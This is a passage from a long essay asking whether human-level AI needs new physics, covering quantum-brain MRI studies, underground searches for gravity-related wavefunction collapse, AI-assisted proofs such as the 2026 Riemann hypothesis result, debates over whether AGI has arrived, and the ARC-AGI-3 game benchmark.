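Christian Kerskens and David López Pérez of Trinity College Dublin looked for entanglement in whole human brains with a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner. They borrowed the idea from research on quantum gravity that if an unknown system can entangle two objects that obey quantum mechanics, it can't be entirely classical. In their experiment, the objects were the spins of hydrogen nuclei in the brain's water, and the unknown system was the brain's activity.

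Kerskens and López Pérez set up an MRI scanner to suppress the usual signal and leave signals that involve several spins at once. In awake people, small bursts appeared in step with the heartbeat. The bursts faded when people fell asleep, and in a follow-up study they varied with scores on a test of short-term memory. Kerskens and López Pérez concluded that the brain might be using quantum computation.

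Warren S. Warren, a specialist in magnetic resonance, disputed this. Each heartbeat makes the brain pulsate and moves blood and other fluids, and MRI is very sensitive to motion. Signals that involve several spins also arise without special entanglement, because distant nuclei act on one another through their magnetic fields. Small changes to the scanner's settings can create or eliminate such signals. Wiest objects that Warren offered no classical account of the signal, but Ma and Wang report that he named pulsation and flow among the possible causes. Warren didn't show that they produce this particular signal.

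The link with sleep doesn't prove that the bursts are related to thinking, since heart rate and blood pressure also change when people fall asleep. Kerskens and López Pérez say they controlled for such effects and have called for tests at several centres. When Ma and Wang published their review in April 2026, no independent group had reported a peer-reviewed replication. A further check would be to run the same scan on a container of fluid that pulses like a brain, since bursts there would show that thinking isn't needed to produce them.

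### From losing consciousness to losing an ability

Even if every positive result held up, AGI might not need any of the processes involved. Human brains need oxygen to do arithmetic, but pocket calculators don't. Similarly, if an anaesthetic worked by disturbing quantum states, that would show that human brains need those states to stay conscious, but not that a machine needs them to do a person's work.

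Wiest offers reasons to think that a quantum brain would perform better, though he calls this evidence circumstantial. He notes that a standard model of memory with 100 simple nerve cells reliably stores only 15 or 20 patterns, while a quantum version could store exponentially more, but brains need not work like that model. Quantum formulas also predict some odd features of human judgement, such as the way people's answers change with the order of the questions, but psychologists can calculate these predictions on a laptop.

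A better experiment would interfere with the proposed quantum process in people who stay awake. Isotopes could do this for Fisher's theory, but for Orch OR, researchers would first need a treatment that shortens the life of the superposition without changing transport along microtubules. Neither the volunteers nor the testers would know who had received the treatment. All the volunteers would then try unfamiliar problems and take tests of alertness and reaction time. If reasoning got worse while alertness, blood flow and the ordinary electrical behaviour of neurons stayed the same, the quantum process would probably contribute to human intelligence.

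To test whether a quantum process in neurons requires new physics, researchers could compare a small network of living neurons that learns a task with two simulations, one without the quantum process and one that includes it under the standard rules of quantum mechanics. If only the second simulation learned as well as the tissue, the neurons would be using known quantum mechanics. If both simulations failed, and collapse outcomes in the tissue departed from the standard probabilities in a way that helped it find right answers, that would be strong evidence for the law Penrose thinks is missing from physics. Even then, AGI would need the process only if machines without it kept failing at such tasks no matter how engineers built them.

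## Experiments on gravity-related collapse of quantum states

Penrose expects gravity to collapse a superposition in any object with enough mass, whether a mirror, a crystal or a brain, so physicists can look for the law he thinks is missing without studying neurons. This prediction is the only part of his case for non-computable thought that both departs from known physics and gives a number that a laboratory could check.

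That number is the lifetime of a superposition, t = ħ/E_G. If δρ is the difference between the two superposed arrangements of mass, then

E_G = (G/2) ∬ δρ(r) δρ(r′) / |r − r′| d³r d³r′,

where G is Newton's gravitational constant. The Hungarian physicist Lajos Diósi had reached the same formula earlier by a different route, so physicists speak of the Diósi-Penrose model. The shared name hides an important difference, as Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?*, explain. Penrose proposes only a lifetime. Diósi, one of their co-authors, also wrote down a dynamics, an equation for what happens from moment to moment, in which random gravitational fluctuations constantly jostle every particle.

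Both versions need a length, R₀, over which to spread each particle's mass. If all the mass sat at a point, E_G would be infinite and every superposition would collapse at once. For a particle of mass m in two well-separated places, E_G is roughly Gm²/R₀, so a smaller R₀ means a faster collapse. Diósi at first set R₀ to the size of an atomic nucleus, about 10⁻¹⁵ metres, but the fluctuations in his version would then warm a gas by roughly ten degrees a day, which has not been observed. R₀ has since become an adjustable constant that experiments try to determine. Penrose instead sets R₀ equal to the spread of a nucleus's quantum state, which leaves nothing to adjust. This gives about 5 × 10⁻¹² metres in a germanium crystal cooled with liquid nitrogen.

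### Why Diósi's version makes matter radiate

Any electric charge that accelerates gives off radiation, so charged particles that gravity keeps jostling should emit faint X-rays and gamma rays. In Diósi's dynamics, the mean square fluctuation in gravitational potential is proportional to ħG/R₀, and the potential varies over distances of about R₀. A particle's acceleration is the slope of the potential, so the mean square acceleration is proportional to ħG/R₀ divided by R₀², or ħG/R₀³. The power of the radiation is proportional to the square of the acceleration, so doubling R₀ makes the radiation eight times fainter.

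Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues (2021), in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, worked out the number of photons emitted per second at each frequency ω:

dΓ/dω = (2/3) G e² N² N_a / (π^(3/2) ε₀ c³ R₀³ ω).

Here e is the charge of a proton, N the number of protons in each nucleus, N_a the number of atoms, ε₀ the electric constant and c the speed of light. N is squared because the protons in a nucleus are much closer together than the wavelength of the radiation, so they radiate like a single large charge. A germanium nucleus, with 32 protons, should emit 1,024 times as much radiation as one proton.

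Looking for this radiation has a great practical advantage because nobody has to create a superposition. According to Diósi's equation, particles are constantly jostled, so even a lump of metal on a shelf should radiate.

### Three underground searches

Donadi and colleagues looked for this radiation at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, where the rock overhead reduces cosmic rays almost a millionfold. They placed 62 kilograms of very pure copper around a germanium detector, shielded both with more copper and lead, and recorded data for about 62 days. They counted 576 events between 1 and 3.8 million electronvolts, compared with 506 predicted by a simulation of the known radioactivity in the apparatus.

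Collapse should add 1.8 × 10⁻²⁹/R₀³ events in this apparatus, with R₀ in metres. The analysis put R₀ above 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹ metres with 95% probability. The parameter-free version, which uses Penrose's value of R₀, predicts about 140,000 added events, far more than the data allow.

The 70 surplus events are about three times the random scatter expected in a count of 506, but the simulation has errors of its own. If collapse had caused all 70, R₀ would be about 6.4 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, and two later searches would have detected a much stronger signal than their data allow.

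The first of these used the Majorana Demonstrator, a set of germanium detectors in the United States built to look for a rare nuclear decay. *A Search for Spontaneous Radiation from Wavefunction Collapse in the Majorana Demonstrator* (Arnquist, Avignone and colleagues, 2022) found no sign of collapse. *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT* (Aprile, Aalbers and colleagues, 2025) searched data from a dark-matter detector at Gran Sasso that contains several tonnes of liquid xenon, and also found no significant signal.

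The published limits on R₀ aren't directly comparable, because the energy is 8π times larger in Penrose's convention than in Diósi's. Since the radiation is proportional to 1/R₀³, converting a limit from Penrose's convention to Diósi's means dividing it by the cube root of 8π, about 2.9.

| Search | Data | Photon energy (thousand electronvolts) | Published lower limit on R₀ (metres) | Limit in Diósi's convention (metres) |
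|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gran Sasso | About 62 days, germanium and copper | 1,000–3,800 | 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Majorana | 37.5 kilogram-years of germanium | 19–100 | 2.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.7 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| XENONnT | 1.16 tonne-years of xenon | 1–140 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Curceanu and colleagues say that XENONnT improved on the Gran Sasso limit by a factor of 8.3, but they converted only the Majorana figure. Piscicchia, Donadi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation effects as a fingerprint of quantum collapse models at atomic scale*, confirm that the Gran Sasso paper also used Penrose's convention, which makes the improvement a factor of about 24. Penrose's value for germanium is too small in either convention.

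The calculation is harder at low photon energies, where the wavelength is about the width of an atom and radiation from the negative electrons partly cancels radiation from the positive nucleus. The Majorana analysis ignored this cancellation, and Piscicchia and colleagues think someone should redo it. The XENONnT analysis included the cancellation but treated each electron as if it sat at a fixed distance from the nucleus and the other electrons. *Atomic correlation effects in collapse-induced spontaneous radiation* (Manti, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) uses realistic electron clouds instead and predicts less radiation at low energies. That could weaken the XENONnT limit, though probably not by much. If the true rate were half the assumed one, the limit on R₀ would fall by about a fifth.

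### What the searches excluded

Donadi and colleagues concluded in 2021 that they had ruled out Penrose's proposal in its present form. Curceanu and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the 2021 paper, now conclude more narrowly that the searches exclude Diósi's dynamics combined with Penrose's choice of R₀ or any other R₀ below the XENONnT limit. The searches did not test the lifetime formula itself, because the formula alone doesn't predict any radiation.

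Even Diósi's dynamics could be consistent with the X-ray limits, because the predictions assume "white" noise, which is equally strong at all frequencies. Real noise usually fades above some cutoff frequency. If this noise does too, the radiation at photon energy E is multiplied by E_c²/(E_c² + E²), where E_c is the energy corresponding to the cutoff. Arnquist and colleagues mention that theorists often choose a cutoff of 10¹¹ to 10¹² hertz, which would make the radiation at 10,000 electronvolts more than a trillion times fainter and the X-ray limits nearly useless.

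Experiments that look for unexplained heating in very cold equipment are harder to evade in this way. But *On the effectiveness of the collapse in the Diósi-Penrose model* (Figurato, Dirindin and colleagues, 2024) cites a heating limit of only 4.6 × 10⁻¹² metres, just under Penrose's value for germanium. Even the parameter-free version might therefore narrowly survive with suitable noise.

R₀ has an upper limit, because the model must still explain why nobody sees everyday objects in two places at once. Figurato and colleagues considered a square sheet of graphene 25 micrometres across, about the smallest thing the eye can make out. It would take about three seconds to collapse at best, hundreds of times longer than the eye needs to register it. Somewhat larger objects collapse fast enough if R₀ is below about 10⁻⁴ metres. They estimate that radiation searches would have to become 10¹⁸ times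 more sensitive to test the model up to that value, so experiments probably won't rule out the adjustable version for a long time.

### How many tubulins would a brain need?

Orch OR's figure of 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins for a collapse after 25 milliseconds is based on modelling each carbon nucleus as a ball with a radius of 2.5 femtometres (2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres) that separates from itself by the same distance. In 2022 Maaneli Derakhshani, Curceanu, Diósi and two colleagues repeated the calculation with values of R₀ that the Gran Sasso result allows. A larger R₀ lowers the energy that each tubulin contributes, so the number of tubulins needed rose to 4 × 10²³.

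No brain has that many tubulins. Even a generous estimate of 10⁹ per neuron gives a total of only about 10²⁰. If all of them took part, collapse would still take about 100 seconds, far too long for a thought. Newer versions of Orch OR propose ten million collapses a second, which would need about 10²⁹ tubulins. Physics World's *Quantum theory of consciousness put in doubt by underground experiment* (2022) reported the conclusion that Orch OR is "highly implausible" when it relies on the simplest model of gravity-related collapse.

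The philosopher McQueen (2023), in *Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?*, accepts the calculation but replies that it refutes a version of Orch OR that nobody had advocated, since the theory does not use Diósi's dynamics. In Penrose's picture, collapse happens instantly and reaches back in time, so that afterwards the particle has always been in roughly one place. Because nothing jolts the particle, it should not radiate. McQueen admits that the idea still lacks exact mathematics. He thinks Penrose may reasonably wait for better concepts, since the precise models ran into trouble by relying on existing ones.

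He is right that the radiation searches don't refute Orch OR as its inventors describe it. But Donadi and colleagues derive Diósi's equation from the theory's lifetime formula plus one assumption, that superpositions decay at random moments, as radioactive atoms do. *Conscious active inference II*, a paper that applies Orch OR to perception, makes the same comparison with radioactive decay. Anyone who takes the comparison literally has to explain why the searches haven't found the radiation that Diósi's equation predicts.

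The tubulin count is a problem even without any radiation. Penrose proposes that R₀ is the spread of a nucleus's quantum state. If so, and if this spread is about as large in tubulin as in germanium, R₀ is some 2,000 times the 2.5 femtometres that Orch OR assumed. For such small separations E_G is proportional to 1/R₀³, so the number of tubulins needed changes from 4 × 10²³ to about 3 × 10²⁰, still more than a brain holds. Supporters could assume that the nuclei separate by a larger distance, which would reduce the number needed, but such superpositions would also lose coherence sooner.

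McQueen suggests that Orch OR could use another collapse model instead, such as continuous spontaneous localization, in which a noise field that need not involve gravity causes the collapse. This has also become harder, because Aprile and colleagues excluded the strength and length originally proposed for this model, again assuming white noise.

### Would real collapse be non-computable?

If an experiment found gravity collapsing superpositions as Diósi's equation describes, the result would not help Penrose. He needs the collapse to follow a non-computable rule, and a computer can imitate the random outcomes of Diósi's equation.

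Piscicchia and colleagues point out that collapse must be random, since otherwise people could use it to send messages faster than light. A hidden rule for collapse might still prevent such messages if its outcomes occurred with the frequencies that standard quantum theory predicts. This is conceivable, since digits can look random and still encode undecidable answers, as in Chaitin's example. Neurons would then need some way to decode the outcomes, and Penrose has no equation for the collapse that could be used to work out how they would do this.

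Collapse could be deterministic and still computable. In *Spontaneous wave function collapse from non-local gravitational self-energy*, Jusufi, Singleton and Lobo (2026) propose a fully deterministic model, which they say avoids the Gran Sasso limit. The model adds a gravitational term to the usual quantum equation, and computers can approximate equations of this kind.

Measurements alone could not settle the matter either, because any finite list of outcomes could be printed by some program. Physicists would have to confirm a precise law of collapse and then prove mathematically that no program can follow it, and biologists would still have to show that neurons use it.

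### Putting a heavy object in two places

Testing the lifetime formula directly means putting something fairly heavy into a superposition and timing how long it lasts. In 2003 Penrose and three colleagues proposed doing this with a tiny mirror of about 10⁻¹² kilograms, which should collapse after 2 to 13 milliseconds. The difficulty is to combine enough mass, distance and time in one experiment, as some examples from Donadi and colleagues show:

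| Object | Mass (kilograms) | Separation | What falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubidium atoms | 1.4 × 10⁻²⁵ | Half a metre | Mass |
| Large molecules | About 4 × 10⁻²³ | Hundreds of nanometres | Mass |
| Vibrations of carbon atoms in diamond | About 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹¹ metres | Time (about 10⁻¹² seconds) |

A newer method is designed to avoid decoherence, which destroys interference just as collapse would. James Tagg and colleagues suggested it in 2024 for mirrors containing about 10²¹ atoms. *Decoherence-free measurement of wavefunction collapse with interferometers in quantum superpositions* (Quandt-Wiese, 2025) analyses a simpler version. A single photon may or may not trigger a sensor. If it does, a small actuator shifts one mirror of an interferometer, a device that splits a light beam and recombines it. This setup should put the mirror in a superposition of its shifted and unshifted positions.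 Further photons then pass through the interferometer one at a time. While the superposition lasts, Quandt-Wiese expects them to reach the detector at a rate between those for the two mirror positions. When the superposition collapses, the rate should jump to that of one position, and the timing of these jumps over many runs would give the superposition's lifetime.

This relies on the doubtful assumption that detecting the photons doesn't disturb the mirror's superposition. In ordinary quantum mechanics, each detection gives a little information about where the mirror is. Runs that end with a shifted mirror should therefore show the shifted rate from the start, with no jump. If experimenters saw no jumps, they couldn't tell whether the mirror had collapsed very quickly or the assumption was wrong.

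An interference experiment like the one proposed in 2003 would give a clearer answer. If a mirror stayed in superposition for much longer than ħ/E_G, the lifetime formula would be false, and Orch OR would fail too, whatever dynamics Penrose eventually supplied. If the interference disappeared after about ħ/E_G, physicists would first suspect stray gas or heat. They could check by repeating the experiment with an object of the same size and surface but a denser interior. Gravity-related collapse should speed up with the square of the density, while collisions with gas molecules should have about the same effect as before.

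## What machine proofs in mathematics show about the need for new physics

Physicists may need many years to measure how long a mirror's quantum superposition takes to collapse, but another test of Penrose's ideas has already begun. He chose mathematics as the field where human understanding goes beyond computation, and he expects machines without that understanding to do worse than mathematicians. In 2026, AI systems running on ordinary chips settled many problems that mathematicians had failed to solve.

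### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis implies that the prime numbers are spread along the number line as evenly as they could be. It happens to be the kind of claim that Penrose's argument is about, namely that some computation never halts. In 2002 Jeffrey Lagarias published a proof that the hypothesis is true exactly when

σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + e^(Hₙ) ln(Hₙ)

for every whole number n from 1 upwards, where σ(n) is the sum of the numbers that divide n, and Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. A program could test n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stop if the inequality ever failed. To prove the Riemann hypothesis is to prove that this program runs for ever.

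On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, he published the proof only as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a day later the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that the proof was correct and proved the right statement. They had run it through several independent checkers. Luke Sernau and collaborators have since produced a version of about 76,000 lines, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days*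 (2026).

Alpöge chose the direction, starting from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who had proved a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Stepanov relied on a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude replaced it with a chain of "theta lifts", which turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude suggested using √X links for a sum over the primes up to X. In his announcement, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge mentions tens of such contributions and writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He also admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out.

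The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the person and the program to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse", in a news report quoted by Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. The later ideas in the proof came from the program, and the person guiding it could not fully follow them. A defender of Penrose could still credit the person with all the understanding, but that would account only for the start of the proof.

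The proof is weaker evidence that machines have overtaken people. Brian Conrey, an expert on the hypothesis, doubted that any human had come close to finding such a proof, according to the Turkish broadcaster NTV's *1 milyon dolarlık bilmece* (2026). But on the same day, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete draft of more than 900 pages that takes a different approach and uses no AI. His former thesis adviser, Brian Conrad, said it was credible and had no major gaps.

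### Proofs with less human guidance

Other results are harder to attribute to human guidance. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among n points in a plane. Alberto (2026), in *The Month AI Conquered Math*, quotes a description of this as the first prominent open problem that AI had solved autonomously. In August an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training told Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. According to *150-річна загадка на мільйон доларів*, from the Ukrainian news agency РБК-Україна, the model then organised its own work for a day and a half, using 60 subagents and trying 650 ideas. It did not prove the hypothesis, but it improved a long-standing related result.

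On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs, both checked in the proof assistant Lean, that two classes of polynomials called VP and VNP are different. VP consists, roughly, of polynomials that a computer can evaluate with relatively few additions and multiplications. VNP also includes certain sums with exponentially many terms, and Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that some of these can't be evaluated with comparably few operations. VentureBeat reports that Claude wrote Anthropic's paper. According to the paper, only AI readers had judged whether the Lean statements match the informal ones.

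On 2 December Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem, which is about operators, or rules for moving the points of a space. The question was whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (a space with lengths and angles) maps some smaller closed subspace, other than the point zero alone, into itself. Claude constructed an operator that does not. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. Go Check Yourself rebuilt the Lean version, ran three checkers on it and confirmed that the formal statement matches the original problem (*GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, 2026).

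Some counterexamples reveal little about understanding. In July Claude disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when certain polynomial functions can be reversed, by producing a single formula. According to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery*, the mathematician Andrew Blumberg said this was just what he expected of AI, since machines can check large numbers of polynomials. His point doesn't apply to the invariant subspace problem. A Hilbert space has infinitely many subspaces, so confirming the counterexample requires a proof that covers them all at once.

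People also disagree about how much of OpenAI's work on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, was search. The famous problem about these equations is whether a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI announced that its agents had proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, a version the official problem statement allows. Life.ru's *Ответ есть, а объяснения нет* reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours. Deutschlandfunk's *Peter Scholze will Lösung mathematischer Probleme nicht der KI überlassen* (2026) reports a dispute over whether this counts as the AI's own achievement if humans supplied the strategy and thousands of agents carried out a "brute-force search".

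The proof comes with a Lean version that certifies its validity, as De Toffoli and Duede (2026) note in *After Math*. In late November mathematicians had still not worked through the whole proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution but requires publication in a refereed journal followed by two years of scrutiny. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University have announced a stronger result, in which the flow breaks down without any outside force. They posted it as a rough draft and had not yet published the numerical certificate needed to confirm it, according to *Levent Alpöge ne yaptı?* (2026).

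### What exhaustive search can do in principle

A true brute-force search for a proof would work like this:

1. List every possible string of symbols, starting with the shortest.
2. Run a proof checker on each string.
3. Stop when a string turns out to be a proof of the desired statement.

This program eventually finds a proof of any theorem that has one in the chosen formal system, and runs forever if the statement has no proof there. So no theorem with a formal proof is beyond computation, however hard people find it, and proving the Riemann hypothesis would not require a non-computable mind. Proofs found within a system don't refute Penrose's claim in principle, which is about seeing that a whole system of rules is sound and therefore that its Gödel sentence is true.

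The machine proofs do count heavily against his expectation about performance. An alphabet of 100 symbols gives 10^200 possible strings of 100 characters. If the lines of the shorter Riemann proof average 40 characters, it is one of about 10^6,000,000 strings of its length, and no computer could find it by checking every such string. Claude tried 650 ideas in its August run, so it must have been very good at choosing which ideas to try, which is a large part of what people mean by mathematical insight.

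Maudlin imagined a table of prepared replies that could imitate a person, and Penrose reasonably objected that it would have to be exponentially larger than the person. That objection doesn't apply to Claude, which fits in a data centre. Research-level mathematics evidently doesn't require a non-computable faculty, at least for finding proofs.

It is harder to show that the rules themselves are sound. Two of the programs that checked the Riemann proof, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. By Gödel's second theorem, such a proof must either assume something beyond the rules that the checker enforces or show only that the checker applies those rules correctly. At some point people have to trust the axioms, and Penrose thinks they can because they understand what the axioms mean.

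In *Can computers become conscious?*, a 2016 reply to Penrose, Aaronson describes only a limited trust in the consistency of mathematical axioms. He would bet his left leg that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and the usual axioms of set theory seem consistent to him. If someone adds a very strong axiom about infinite sets, he has no idea whether the result is consistent. He forms these opinions by fallible trial and error, and Gödel's theorem does not stop a program from doing the same.

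The proof of the Riemann hypothesis supports Aaronson. Koellner's example of a short system whose consistency nobody could determine was Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis as an extra axiom. That system is now known to be consistent, because the hypothesis has been proved. Mathematicians had believed this for decades, but the first completed proof came from a person and a computer program working together, not from mathematicians looking at the axioms and seeing that they were sound.

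*Gödel and the logical limits of AI*, a November editorial in The Indian Express, suggests that the incompleteness theorems may still limit AI. They limit what any AI can prove from a fixed set of axioms, but people working from the same axioms face the same limit.

### New concepts and human teachers

Peter Scholze, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, raised a better objection in October. He said that AI had given answers to problems but had not developed a new theory. De Toffoli and Duede likewise argue that, besides solving problems, mathematicians create concepts, ask new questions and connect distant subjects. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London regards the Riemann proof as largely a human achievement because the AI relied on structures that people had built.

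A supporter of Penrose can use this to defend his theory. Perhaps a non-computable faculty produced the great concepts of mathematics, and machines can use them only because people have already written them down. In *The Erdos Unit Distance Problem and Penrose "Understanding"*, the blogger ejhong asked several chatbots in May what Penrose might still think AI cannot do. One of them, Opus, gave a good defence of Penrose. It answered that a finished insight always looks computable afterwards, and that the ability that matters is to keep having new ones. Each Gödel sentence has a proof in some stronger system, but somebody must first see that the stronger system is worth trusting.

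Mathematicians, like AI systems, learn from other people's work, and they spend years doing it. Humanity as a whole, however, had no teacher, while every current AI system learned from human writing. The evidence so far can't rule out that machines depend on concepts they could never have created. But machines have also begun to build on each other's work. On 6 October OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, according to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*. Alpöge's timeline of his own proof begins with an OpenAI announcement from the same day, about a determinant named after Stepanov.

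The Riemann proof may also contain new concepts. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that mathematicians prize the problem partly because they expected a solution to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Even in October he thought it needed "something beyond current AI", and suggested 2050 as a possible date. Either the problem needed less novelty than he thought, or Alpöge and Claude supplied some. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, compared the result to a Rosetta Stone because it would complete partial connections between branches of mathematics. Other mathematicians will need time to judge whether the proof's concepts are new. James Maynard of the University of Oxford says that no human yet fully understands the proof, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

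A proof can show what a machine is able to do even if people find it hard to follow. De Toffoli and Duede think an answer that nobody can understand isn't really a solution, even when a computer has certified it, and that is a sensible view of what mathematics is for. But such a proof can still be useful to mathematicians. The number theorist Dongryul Kim says that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture removed technical difficulties from his own work, although he doesn't know whether anyone understands the proof.

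Penrose also loses the support of Gödel's theorem when the argument moves from proofs to concepts, because the theorem is about what formal systems can prove. A definition is a finite string of symbols, so a program that lists all strings will eventually list every definition anyone could write. The hard part is recognising the fruitful ones, and no theorem rules out computers doing that. Penrose may still be right that machines will never manage it, but his claim is now a prediction about future machines.

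Even if he wins the bet, AGI might not need new physics. Very few professional mathematicians create a theory that others adopt, and most adults never prove a new theorem. A system that could do nearly everything people can do, except create a theory like Riemann's geometry, would still count as human-level by most definitions.

### Results that would count either way

The clearest evidence against Penrose would be a new framework that a machine proposed without a human hint and that mathematicians then adopted. The framework should help them with problems it was not designed for, since it is easy to invent a definition that makes one proof shorter.

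A historical experiment could address the worry about human teachers. In 1963 Paul Cohen invented forcing, a method of building new models of set theory, to show that the usual axioms cannot prove the continuum hypothesis, a conjecture about the sizes of infinite sets. Researchers could train a system only on texts written before 1963, making sure that nothing later had slipped in, and ask it whether the axioms settle the question. If it came up with forcing, or something equally powerful, it would have made one of the conceptual leaps that are supposed to require understanding. Failure would mean less, because there might be too few older texts to train a good system.

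Penrose's side could look for a human advantage in judging which axioms to trust. This takes skill, and experts sometimes get it wrong. William Reinhardt, whose work on provability Koellner uses, proposed an axiom about enormous infinite sets, and in 1971 Kenneth Kunen published a proof that it contradicts the usual axioms of set theory. Logicians could write a few hundred unfamiliar axiom systems, hide contradictions in half of them, and ask mathematicians and machines to pick out the consistent ones without time for a full search. Aaronson's account implies that a well-trained program should do about as well as people. If mathematicians consistently did much better, regardless of the machines' training method or computing power, Penrose would have the kind of evidence that his argument from Gödel failed to provide.

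Evidence that human-level AI needs new physics could also emerge more slowly, from a pattern in research. Suppose that for several decades machines quickly solved every problem within reach of existing concepts, then got stuck until a person supplied a new concept. Better training might still end this pattern. But the longer it lasted despite changes in how engineers built the machines, the more seriously physicists should take the idea that brains use something chips lack.

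## How close present systems come to definitions of general intelligence

AGI means being able to do almost everything people can do with their minds, and proving theorems is only one of those things. Some academics and company leaders think AI running on ordinary chips already qualifies as AGI. If they are right, AGI has come early and without new physics.

### Claims that AGI has arrived

In a February 2026 comment in Nature, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued that large language models already have general intelligence. According to Erika Johnson's summary for the university, they think general intelligence requires strong ability in many fields, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. It doesn't require perfection or mastery of everything, because no human has either.

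Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three levels. A system at the Turing-test level can read, write and hold a conversation. One at the expert level wins gold medals in academic olympiads and solves PhD-level problems in several fields. One at the superhuman level makes revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make. Chen and colleagues place the leading models at the expert level and answer objections by comparing models with people. They respond to the objection that models sometimes state falsehoods by noting that people have false memories. They respond to the objection that models have no bodies by citing Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

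Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that this changes the meaning of the term. AGI originally meant flexible competence in a wide range of situations, including unfamiliar ones, and they think high test scores are poor evidence of that. They also argue that a model can give the right answer for the wrong reasons. In one experiment, people and language models often agreed about how reliable news sources were. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or decline to judge, while the models still gave confident verdicts.

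A difference in how machines think matters to a question about capability only if it changes what they do in some situation. It did in the news experiment, so this objection is better than the general complaint that models are only "statistical approximation". Some of the critics' other evidence is less convincing now. They describe AI's solutions to some of Erdős's problems as fast recombination of existing techniques, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is much harder to describe that way.

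Industry claims came with less supporting argument. In March, Jensen Huang of Nvidia said "I think we've achieved AGI" in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, who had defined AGI as a system that could start and run a technology company worth over a billion dollars. Huang pointed out that Fridman hadn't said the company must last (Jacobs, 2026, *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*). He also put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero, which would mean that current systems are not AGI by most definitions.

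On 3 September OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era". He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Three days later Jensen Huang wrote that AGI had arrived and, in the same post, promised 400,000 more of the chips his company sells, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

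Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who co-wrote the reply to Chen and colleagues, answered within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". According to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), Marcus accepted that Astra was a real advance in areas such as programming but thought it fell short of conventional definitions. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* criticises both men, Huang for marketing and Marcus for demanding abilities closer to superintelligence.

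### Games without instructions

The most striking evidence for Astra's generality comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games. Players get no instructions and have to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The games don't rely on language or factual knowledge, so a model can't succeed by remembering what it has read.

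About 500 members of the public tried the games, and people can solve all of them. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions taken by the players who finished it. Counting actions matters because a program could otherwise succeed by trying everything. Earlier in 2026, leading models scored close to zero. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around it.

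A language model retains nothing from one request to the next unless some other program stores it and sends it back. The program that does this, and passes the model's moves to the game, is called a harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. Astra can write notes to itself and carry them forward, but loses the rest of its reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, so it can take up its earlier thoughts where it left off. ARC Prize ran both at six settings for how much Astra reasons before it acts:

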